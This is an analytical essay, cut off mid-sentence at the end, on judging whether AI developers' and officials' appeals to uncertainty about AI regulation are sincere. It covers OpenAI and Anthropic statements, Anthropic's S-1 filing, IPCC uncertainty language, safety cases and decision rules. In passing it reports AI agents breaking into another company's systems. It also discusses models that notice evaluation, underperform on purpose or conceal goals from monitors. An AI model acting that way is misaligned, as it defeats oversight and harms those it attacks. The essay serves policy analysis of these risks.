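Suppose an observer initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be strategic or sincere. Suppose also that 80% of strategic speakers and 40% of sincere ones fail a given test. One failure then doubles the odds that the speaker is strategic, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. Six failures would raise it above 98% if the tests were independent, but they aren't. After a change of government, an executive may alter his message, stop supporting research and avoid costs all at once, and an observer who counts these as three separate failures will be far too sure of the executive's motives.

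### OpenAI and Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

Both companies have taken positions on regulation often enough for outsiders to apply the tests.

| Date | Speaker | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | An agency should license the most capable models | The technology could go badly wrong |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | New models should pass safety tests before release | They might soon help people make biological weapons |
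| July 2024 | Anthropic | It would support SB 1047 only with amendments | Too much enforcement before any harm |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | The amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | The amendments had improved it, though Anthropic was "not certain" |
| May 2025 | Altman | Prior approval by government would be "disastrous" | American products have to compete |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | It supports SB 53, California's disclosure law | AI will not wait for Congress to agree |
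| 2026 | Amodei | Regulators should be able to block unsafe models, and progress should slow | The risks have arrived |
| October 2026 | Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI | Nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can control it | No serious chance of catastrophe is acceptable |

Altman's two Senate appearances look like the clearest reversal. At the first, recorded by Hendrix, he proposed to a Judiciary subcommittee an agency that could grant a licence to build powerful AI and "take that license away". Two years later Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, asked him how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would be to winning the AI race. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous", according to Lima-Strong's transcript of the hearing (2025).

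In his defence, Altman may have been answering a different question. Cruz's question was leading, and a process for approving AI in general is broader than a licence for a few frontier models. At the same hearing, Altman agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. But licensing is also a form of prior approval, and he could easily have said that he still wanted it for the most dangerous systems. Instead he said he was "nervous about standards being set too early". Asked about standards from the government's measurement institute, he said, "I don't think we need it," though he added that they could be helpful.

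New evidence doesn't explain the change well. Altman talked about computing power, algorithms, data and the risk that people would buy a better product from someone else, but he didn't say that the danger now looked smaller. OpenAI's own evidence pointed to greater danger. Ten weeks after the hearing, the company added safeguards to ChatGPT agent because it could not rule out that the product would help a novice cause severe biological harm.

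Politics had certainly changed. The forum post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that senators mainly discussed how to rein in AI under President Biden and how to build it under President Trump. Altman pleased both audiences. In 2023 the subcommittee's Democratic chairman praised his willingness to "commit to specific action", as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports. In 2025 he faced "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers", in the words of Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*

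Altman may also have changed his mind for a good reason. Understanding AI, a newsletter, argued within days of the 2023 hearing that his licensing plan was not "ready for prime time", and someone who came to agree would naturally worry about premature standards. But people who honestly change their minds can usually say so, and Altman did not tell the Commerce Committee that his earlier proposal had been a mistake. OpenAI had also resisted a specific law while politicians in Washington still favoured rules. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, even as Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2025 OpenAI opposed SB 53, which required much less than a licence.

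By October 2026 Dwyer was again putting the burden of proof on developers. This time new evidence is a better explanation, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that year. OpenAI may also have given something up for safety. A headline in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that it shelved the release of a model over safety concerns. The longer the model stays unreleased, the stronger this is as evidence of sincerity. Dwyer's statement also contradicts Altman's 2025 answer less than it seems to, because a company can believe that developers need an extremely strong case for safety and still not want a government official to judge it.

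Anthropic's record is more consistent, but not entirely so. Amodei now recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company asked only for transparency, because the risks were not yet well defined. Yet in July 2023 he told senators that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, while conceding that the science of testing was young. He may have been thinking of the later state bills when he wrote his recollection, but it makes his move from supporting disclosure to supporting binding rules look more orderly than it was.

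A year after that testimony, in July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support California's SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It objected to a new state regulator and to penalties before any harm had occurred. Legislators made some of the changes it wanted. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added, "we are not certain of this". He also said parts of the bill still seemed concerning or ambiguous, and Anthropic never formally supported it.

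The letter shows how hard it is to judge a sincere-sounding doubt. A company that wanted to please both sides would have written much the same letter, since supporters could quote the first half and opponents the second. Someone who expects a bill to do more good than harm also needs a reason not to support it. An honest reason could be option value, meaning that it can make sense to wait if a bill is only slightly better than nothing and a better one may follow. California did pass another law a year later. The letter also had a downside for Anthropic, because it gave the bill's supporters a helpful sentence when Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill.

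Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence of sincerity, because the law mostly required large developers to do what Anthropic already did and so burdened its rivals more. But a company that only wanted to avoid duties could still have opposed the law, as OpenAI did.

Both Altman and Amodei asked for the strongest rules in 2023, when Congress had no bill close to passing, and both were less supportive of rules that legislators had written. This looks strategic, because supporting a law that nobody is about to pass commits the speaker to nothing, but sensible people also become less supportive when they read the details. A reader can tell these apart by asking what the speaker proposes in place of the bill. Anthropic listed amendments in 2024, which legislators could accept or reject. Altman said in 2025 that industry should work out the standards first and a government body could then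 adopt them.

### Amodei's change of mind about slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, but that slowing down made sense now. People often invent such reasons afterwards, so it matters whether he held this one at the time, and he seems to have. In a March 2023 essay on its views about safety, Anthropic argued that its most serious concerns might arise only with systems close to human ability, and that researchers would struggle to make progress without access to them.

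The two reasons he gives for changing his mind, faster AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, both date from 2026. Someone who sincerely held his earlier view could well have changed their mind at that point.

His interests shifted at the same time. The best-known pause proposal of 2023 would have stopped the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, which would have left Anthropic behind. By September 2026 Anthropic was ahead, and a company in the lead has less to fear from a slowdown that applies to everyone. The evidence and his interests could each explain the change, so the change alone can't show which caused it.

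Cases in which a party's stated position conflicts with its interests are more useful. Amodei's plan is not a very good example. In September he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whatever others did, but he left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and then among governments. He argued that this would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The Straits Times noted that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. The release was consistent with his position, since he had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, but it involved no sacrifice.

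Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that the company will give something up. It refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court found in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

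Anthropic lost business that it could have kept by giving way in a dispute over how a customer may use a model. This is evidence that the company's leaders will lose business over a principle, but only indirect evidence of whether they would do so over a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. Readers can use it to compare what the company tells investors with what it tells policymakers, which is rarely possible, but they need to know why such filings are so gloomy.

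Investors can sue if a registration statement omits a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. Specific warnings also help a company defend its more optimistic statements in court. Omitting a risk that materializes can hurt a company far more than warning of one that never does, so lawyers list nearly everything, from runaway AI to the departure of key staff.

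The length of a company's list of risk factors proves very little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives 69,800 words for Anthropic's list and 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, and few people think quantum computers threaten humanity's survival. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is a closer comparison. Its list took about 38 pages against Anthropic's 93, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Companies in the same business evidently have some choice about how much to disclose.

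The filing's wording is more revealing. It says that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence). An investor could read this without learning whether the company shares the concern. Amodei does share it, and Nolan reports that he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

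Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He seems right about the tone. But a lawyer would have a good reason to leave out Amodei's percentage even if everyone at Anthropic agreed with it, because it is one man's opinion and investors might take it for a company measurement.

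Anthropic was, if anything, more open with investors than with the public about its doubts over how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its work by a factor of two, though it privately thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its October S-1 it warns that it may not notice a significant speed-up until "after it has occurred" (quoted in Carpenter (2026), *Anthropic's IPO statement*). The two statements don't contradict each other, because the first was about the present and the second is about what the company might miss. But someone who had read only the August statement would have thought that Anthropic could measure the speed-up better than it can.

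Anthropic's statements in the filing about safety tests also agree with what it had already admitted in its risk reports. It says that models which notice they are being evaluated create "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

Anthropic's language about weapons has become firmer. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said only that it could not rule out dangerous help with biological weapons. In the filing, it says its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful assistance to people trying to make such weapons. The simpler explanation for the change is that the filing covers later and stronger models, though a critic could say Anthropic uses a lower standard of proof for investors than for safety decisions.

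The sharpest contrast is over AI that improves AI. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making it the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company might think it has to do something dangerous and intend to do it carefully. But "if at all" suggests that Anthropic might decide not to, and on Mowshowitz's reading it has told investors that this would hurt the business. If Anthropic ever has to choose between holding back and protecting its business, its choice will be better evidence of its beliefs than either document.

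Anthropic's commitment to safety also comes across differently to the two audiences. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Elsewhere, according to The Straits Times's report on a draft, Anthropic says that the returns on its safety work are unclear and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that the company also lists "political backlash" against its views on safety as a risk. This is only slight evidence that Anthropic expects its position to harm it, because its lawyers would have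 listed that risk anyway.

A filing also has a narrower purpose than a policy essay. It discloses risks because they "could adversely affect our business". The State of AI, an online publication, observes that securities law is written as if the worst outcome were financial, and that lawyers could argue over whether extinction is the most material risk ever filed or a category error. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic's risk reports already provide some of that information, though they are harder to sue over than a filing.

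### An investor, a senator and a critic

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has asked for evidence more insistently than either company. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen asked people who fear AI two good questions in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" The essay also predicted that every child would have an infinitely patient AI tutor and that AI would make wars less deadly, but it gave no test that could falsify those predictions. Andreessen went further in a manifesto that fall, writing that slowing AI down would cause deaths and that such preventable deaths were a form of murder.

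He clearly holds benefits and harms to different standards. His best defence would be that technology has a long record of making people richer and healthier, while AI has no record of catastrophe. That supports general optimism about AI, but not confidence that a particular regulation would cause deaths. The double standard doesn't show that he is insincere, though. Enthusiasts with no fund to protect often make the same mistake, and he has held similar views about technology for many years.

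Among officials, Cruz has an even more lopsided standard. At the 2025 hearing he said that heavy regulation explained why Europe's economy had fallen so far behind America's since 1993. He then attributed virtually all of the gap to two things. One was shale oil and gas, which has little to do with how Europe regulates the internet. He also said that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", though both houses of California's legislature had passed it. After the hearing he called the consequences of losing the AI race to China "catastrophic" (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). That may be true, but it is a forecast about something that has never happened, as is the forecast that AI will escape human control.

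Cruz also does badly on the test of whether a speaker supports gathering evidence. He complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had laid the groundwork for audits and risk assessments, and compared government guidance on best practice to something out of Orwell. Someone unsure about the danger should want at least the assessments, but Cruz didn't claim to be unsure. He has long believed that light regulation made the American internet succeed, and people can ignore evidence out of conviction as easily as out of self-interest. The tests can therefore show that a speaker is careless with evidence without showing that he is being strategic.

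Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic who asked the Senate to restrain automated AI research, does better on two tests. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would not take former employees' shares.) His research group also made its own warnings less urgent in late 2025, when it published a model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had.

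He does worse at naming evidence that would reassure him, because he expects dangerous systems to pass most tests. His willingness to make sacrifices for his views shows that he believes them, but not that he is right, since people have given up fortunes for false prophecies. A legislator still has to examine a sincere witness's argument, and she should examine an insincere witness's argument just as carefully, because it may be sound.

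### What a few quotations cannot show

These cases are a poor sample because all of them are famous, and several are famous because the statements clash. Suppose an executive makes 200 public remarks about regulation in three years, and ten of them seem to contradict the rest because he was tired, joking or answering a badly framed question. A critic could pair any of those ten with one of the other 190 to make him look inconsistent, and an admirer could pick two of the 190 to make him look consistent.

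Companies also speak through different people, so some apparent changes in a company's position are only changes of speaker. Altman had a few moments to answer Cruz at a hearing where he had already departed from his script, whereas Anthropic's lawyers had months to draft the S-1. Dwyer may hold stricter views than her chief executive.

Counting statements systematically would be better than choosing examples. The study by Tran and colleagues of comments to federal agencies is systematic, but it measured how often commenters cited sources. It did not analyse testimony or track anyone's position over time, so it can't show whether a company's doubts changed with the evidence or with its interests. A study that could show this would collect every statement each speaker made about AI rules, including routine ones. Readers who weren't told who the speaker was would then record whether each statement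 used uncertainty to argue for or against an obligation, and what evidence the speaker asked for.

Even then, the researchers would need a comparison group, because the same events could have changed everyone's views. Suppose that support for licensing fell by 40 percentage points in AI companies' statements between 2023 and 2025. If it also fell by 35 points among academics with no commercial interest in AI, new arguments or a new political mood would explain most of the change. If it fell by only five points among the academics, the companies' interests would be a much more likely cause. Academics also have interests, in grants and reputation, but these would hide the difference only if they had shifted in the same direction over the same two years.

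## What honest handling of deep uncertainty would require

Outsiders can seldom prove why someone cites uncertainty, but they can ask for statements that are hard to reinterpret later. Anyone who argues from uncertainty, for or against an obligation, could meet five requirements:

1. Give a range for the risk and explain what it rests on, or say that nobody can give one.
2. Separate what people have observed from what the speaker judges.
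3. State the default while the question stays open, and who bears the cost if that default is a mistake.
4. Name in advance the evidence that would change the decision.
5. Let someone else judge whether that evidence has arrived.

Meeting these requirements would stop a speaker who uses uncertainty strategically from deciding later what his doubts meant, and would be only a small burden on an honest speaker. The requirements therefore help even when nobody can tell which kind of speaker is talking. Climate scientists and safety engineers already have working methods for meeting most of them.

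### How climate scientists state their doubts

Many teams of authors write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Readers need to know that two chapters mean the same thing by "likely". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the teams a common language with two scales.

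The first scale is for confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, which are not probabilities.

The second scale describes how likely an outcome is. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

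Authors may be only as precise as their knowledge allows. If they understand the processes poorly or can't measure them, they report the state of the evidence and agreement and explain what the outcome depends on, without giving a probability or a confidence level. With better knowledge they can give a direction, then an order of magnitude, a range, a probability and finally a full distribution. They must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% may have weighed the arguments or may simply not know, and this rule would require them to say which.

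For each key finding, authors also write a "traceable account" of the evidence, the assumptions and how they combined them. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion.

They also want authors to assess a cause separately from its effect, which would help in arguments about AI. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and another puts it at 20%. Both may think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if companies build AI that can outwit everyone. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that companies will build it and the second is sure they will, so they disagree only about what companies will build.

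The IPCC's vocabulary works less well for disasters. Jacob Coxon told the New York City Council that a loss of control was "more likely than not", a phrase the IPCC has sometimes used for any probability above 50%, whether 51% or 99%. Alex Turner's "roughly one in three" falls on the border between "unlikely" and "about as likely as not". An official who called a one-in-three chance of an AI takeover "unlikely" would be using the scale correctly but would mislead almost everyone, so it is safer to give the probability of a catastrophe as a number.

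IPCC authors would probably report limited evidence and low agreement, without publishing either man's estimate as a joint finding. A witness can describe the evidence in the same terms and then offer a personal guess, labelled as one.

### How a safety case works

The IPCC assesses evidence but doesn't decide what anyone may build. Engineers have a method that does lead to a decision, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that companies in industries such as energy and transport used to show safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push companies to assess the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, a company has to argue that the whole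 system is safe.

It has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a sketch for a model that anyone with a free account can use:

- The scope describes the model, its users and its safeguards. It includes a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and other software, and for some extra training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer needs a new case.
- The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million.
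- The argument is that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks each of several dangerous abilities.
- The evidence includes test results, expert advice on where to draw the lines, and a report from outsiders who attacked the model.

A reviewer then checks the safety case, assuming the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. This makes the default explicit, which many of the companies' frameworks fail to do. A company writing a safety case has to explain why a model below a threshold is safe enough, whereas a framework sets out what the company will do when a model reaches the threshold. In a safety case, Anthropic would have had to say how far below a threshold was "sufficiently far".

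No developer could demonstrate from experience that it had met the objective in the sketch. By the rule of three, that would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer would therefore have to rely mostly on argument, and arguments can easily be wrong. If a case depends on four independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 81% sure that all four are true. A false claim wouldn't necessarily lead to a disaster, but 81% confidence is far too low to show that the risk is as small as one in ten million.

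Critics say safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The criticism seems especially strong for AI, where a developer may know far more about its model than the reviewer does. Requiring developers to include the best argument against their own conclusion would help, as would letting reviewers run their own tests.

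The two methods cover different requirements:

| Requirement | IPCC language | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| A range and its basis | Likelihood scale and traceable account | A stated objective, with evidence that the system meets it |
| Evidence apart from judgement | Separate ratings for evidence and agreement | Separate sections for evidence, argument and assumptions |
| Default and cost of error | None, since the IPCC makes no such decisions | The system counts as unsafe, so the developer bears the cost of delay |
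| What would change the decision | None | Conditions under which the case no longer holds |
| Another judge | Review editors check that authors use the language consistently | An independent reviewer, and sometimes a regulator |

### Choosing a duty without agreed probabilities

A legislature has to choose even when its witnesses are perfectly honest. One rule for choosing without probabilities is minimax regret. A legislator's regret is how much worse her choice turns out than the best choice she could have made had she known the truth. Under the rule, she picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

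Suppose she can choose between imposing no duty, requiring testing and disclosure, and requiring government approval before each release. The costs below are invented, and include the burden of the duty and any damage from AI.

| Option | Cost if risk is low | Cost if risk is high | Regret if low | Regret if high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Testing and disclosure | 2 | 40 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
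| Pre-approval | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If the risk is high, pre-approval is the best option, at a cost of 10. Disclosure would cost 40, so its regret is 30. If the risk is low, pre-approval would cost 20 and doing nothing would cost 0, so the regret for pre-approval is 20. That is the smallest figure in the last column, so pre-approval is the choice under the rule.

A legislator who is willing to assign a probability, q, to the risk being high may choose differently. The expected cost is 100q with no duty, 2 + 38q with disclosure, and 20 − 10q with pre-approval. Disclosure has the lowest expected cost when q is between about 3% and 37.5%. Below that range, having no duty is best, and above it, pre-approval is best. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of high risk would therefore choose disclosure rather than the option that minimax regret recommends.

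The rule's choice also depends on the costs. If pre-approval would cost 35 in the low-risk case, perhaps because officials are slow, its largest regret rises to 35 and the rule selects disclosure. Another cautious rule, which selects the option with the lowest worst-case *cost*, would still select pre-approval, because 35 is less than 40.

Even an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the figure of 35 stays and the list gains a complete halt, which costs 60 if the risk is low and nothing if it is high. The best possible cost in the high-risk case falls from 10 to 0, so the largest regret for disclosure rises from 30 to 40. Pre-approval stays at 35 and wins again, even though the halt itself, with a regret of 60, could not have won. A lobbyist who understood this could steer the result by deciding which options go on the list.

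No decision rule removes the need to state assumptions. Minimax regret avoids probabilities, but the user still has to list the options and estimate how bad each outcome would be, and nobody can estimate the harm from an AI catastrophe much better than its probability.

Robust decision making focuses on those assumptions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it from their work on deep uncertainty. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. The participants first agree on the options and on what would count as success. Analysts then use a computer model to test each option in many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. The participants use the results to improve the options, and the analysts test them again.

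David Robalino and Lempert used an early version to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. They tested each option in 1,611 possible futures. All the futures were consistent with the history of the late twentieth century, but their projected emissions for the middle of the twenty-first differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination of taxes and subsidies performed well across the range, so people could support it without agreeing on a forecast.

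The same approach works on the small example above. With the original costs, a legislator who puts the chance of high risk at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 30% should both choose disclosure, so they needn't settle their disagreement. Analysts can also show legislators when the choice would change, so that they can focus their debate on the chance of high risk and the cost of pre-approval in the low-risk case. If the chance of high risk is 10%, disclosure is better than pre-approval whenever that cost is above about 5. If the chance is 50%, disclosure is better only when the cost is above 32.

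Robust strategies are often adaptive, starting with one measure and switching to another if a warning sign appears. Suppose the government begins with disclosure and moves to pre-approval if tests reveal a danger, at a cost of 4 if the risk is low and 18 if it is high. The largest regret is then 8, much lower than for any of the original options. But if the tests miss the danger, the government stays with disclosure and the cost is 40. If they miss it more than about 55% of the time, pre-approval from the start has the smaller regret again. Kokotajlo's warning that models recognise tests is therefore an objection to this plan too.

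The method has weaknesses when applied to AI. Climate analysts can check their models against decades of data, but nobody has a comparable model of how a disclosure law affects the chance of losing control of AI. Counting the futures in which a policy does well can also mislead analysts, because a policy that does well in 95 futures out of 100 is not robust if humanity dies out in the other five.

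### Are AI risk estimates worth stating?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, object to the first requirement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none like extinction from AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists. The third is to offer a personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess expressed as a number.

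Their best evidence is a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median for people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38%.

A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of at least 10,000. Yet by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the other forecaster score better, or about a trillion with another common scoring method.

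They are right that a legislator shouldn't accept a figure like "10%" without asking where it came from. But they also write that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk, which is also a forecast about events without precedent. They leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the danger, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify their numbers. That view of the burden of proof is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates. People whom an accident might kill could also ask for a justification they can accept for being exposed to that risk.

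A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to use a number. With the costs in the example, a legislature that imposes no duty acts as if it put the chance of high risk below about 3%. It may have good reasons for doing so, but it should give them.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. This is close to robust decision making, except that they single out the low-risk case. A policy should also be tolerable if the risk is high. They do support forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, because people can score them. Anyone who gives a government a long-range estimate could add short-range ones based on the same reasoning, for instance how many serious incidents companies will report next year. A bad score would be a reason to trust the long-range estimate less, though a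 good score wouldn't prove it right.

A single probability can mislead even when the person giving it is careful. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. A reasonable person asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star. That figure hides the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which exists because they don't know what is on the other three sides.

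Lohn proposes dividing an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%. So does an expert who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and otherwise ignorant, because the method compares only the first two figures. The first expert thinks she understands the situation, while the second thinks almost nobody does. A legislator might fund safeguards after hearing the first expert and research after hearing the second.

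Lohn wants officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are good questions and easy to ask.

The mathematics behind them is harder to rely on. In one of his examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined certainty is 32%. If they represent certainty of safety, a standard method of combining the two views gives about 4%. The answer changes by a factor of almost eight depending on how the analyst interprets what the experts left unsaid. The die example also makes ignorance look easier to measure than it is, because everyone knows a die has six sides.

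### What candour costs

Companies may fear that the public will trust them less if they admit how little they know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

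| What people read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or its source, but the verbal warning lowered trust in both. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, they found that the range slightly reduced trust in the number but hardly affected trust in its source. They also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, and they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw no range.

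These results suggest that a vague admission of uncertainty damages trust more than a precise one, which fits the poor reception of the company witnesses who gave the New York council no figures. But the experiments tested statements about present facts from official or apparently official sources, and most of the ranges were modest. An AI company that put the chance of a catastrophe between 1% and 20% might well lose the public's trust. If so, people would mostly be reacting to the danger rather than to the company's honesty about it, and the company has no right to keep their trust by not mentioning the danger.

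Lawsuits are a more serious worry, though securities law and California's exemption for good-faith statements already give companies some protection when they are candid. Legislators could go further and stop courts from treating a published range as an admission of fault, while keeping a company liable if it ignored evidence it had said would make it stop. Victims could still use the underlying facts, so companies would still have some incentive to stay vague.

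### Whether companies would make a strong case

There are good reasons to doubt that companies will eventually make high-assurance safety cases, as some people in AI safety hope. Such a case would show that the chance of an existential catastrophe is very small, perhaps a fraction of 1%. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems. A company would have to protect the model from the best state hackers, which Karnofsky thought could not be done in time without a pause or something close to one. It would also have to rule out goals that the model had learned to conceal.

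Suppose very favourable tests left a 3% chance of such goals, and the limit was 0.25%. The company would need a further argument to show that the danger was twelve times lower, for example because its monitoring would catch almost every attempt to do harm. METR has already found Anthropic's methods inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment in today's models.

A company that can't make the case is unlikely to stop while its rivals continue, so a voluntary promise to stop might mean very little. A legal requirement could amount to a ban, and legislators who want a ban should say so instead of calling it a documentation rule.

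A developer that misses its safety objective could still publish the objective, say roughly how far short it fell, and explain why it is going ahead. This would be less reassuring than a successful safety case but much more informative than a weak one presented as strong. Similarly, a test adds little to safety if the company will cite a pass but explain away a failure. Tests that could convince outsiders of a danger are more useful to design, because outsiders can act when the company won't.

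### Two statements rewritten

OpenAI's framework requires a halt if a model reaches "Critical" capability, but not clearly if, as with Astra, nobody is sure whether it has. A version that met the five requirements might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> Before each new stage of training, an outside evaluator will have the model attack copies of 60 well-defended systems that OpenAI has not seen. If the model breaks into none of them, its true success rate is probably between 0 and 5%, and training may continue. If it breaks into any, or if the evaluator suspects that it is underperforming on purpose, OpenAI will treat the model as Critical and halt training until the evaluator confirms the required safeguards are in place. The 5% limit is OpenAI's judgement, not a measured boundary between safe and dangerous models. The public will bear most of the harm if the limit is too high, while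 OpenAI will bear the harm of an unnecessary halt. The evaluator will publish its reasons, and OpenAI may change the limit only for models it has not yet begun to train.

The number 60 comes from the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. The clause is strict, because a model that could break into only 1% of such systems would still trigger a halt about 45% of the time. OpenAI might reasonably want a looser test, but it would have to argue for one openly, before it knew the result.

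The testimony in New York needs more repair. The company staff who could not quantify the worst case stressed that they were laser-focused on safety, as Izaguirre paraphrased them. Being focused on safety is an attitude, and no evidence could show that a company has too little of it. An OpenAI witness could have said something like this instead:

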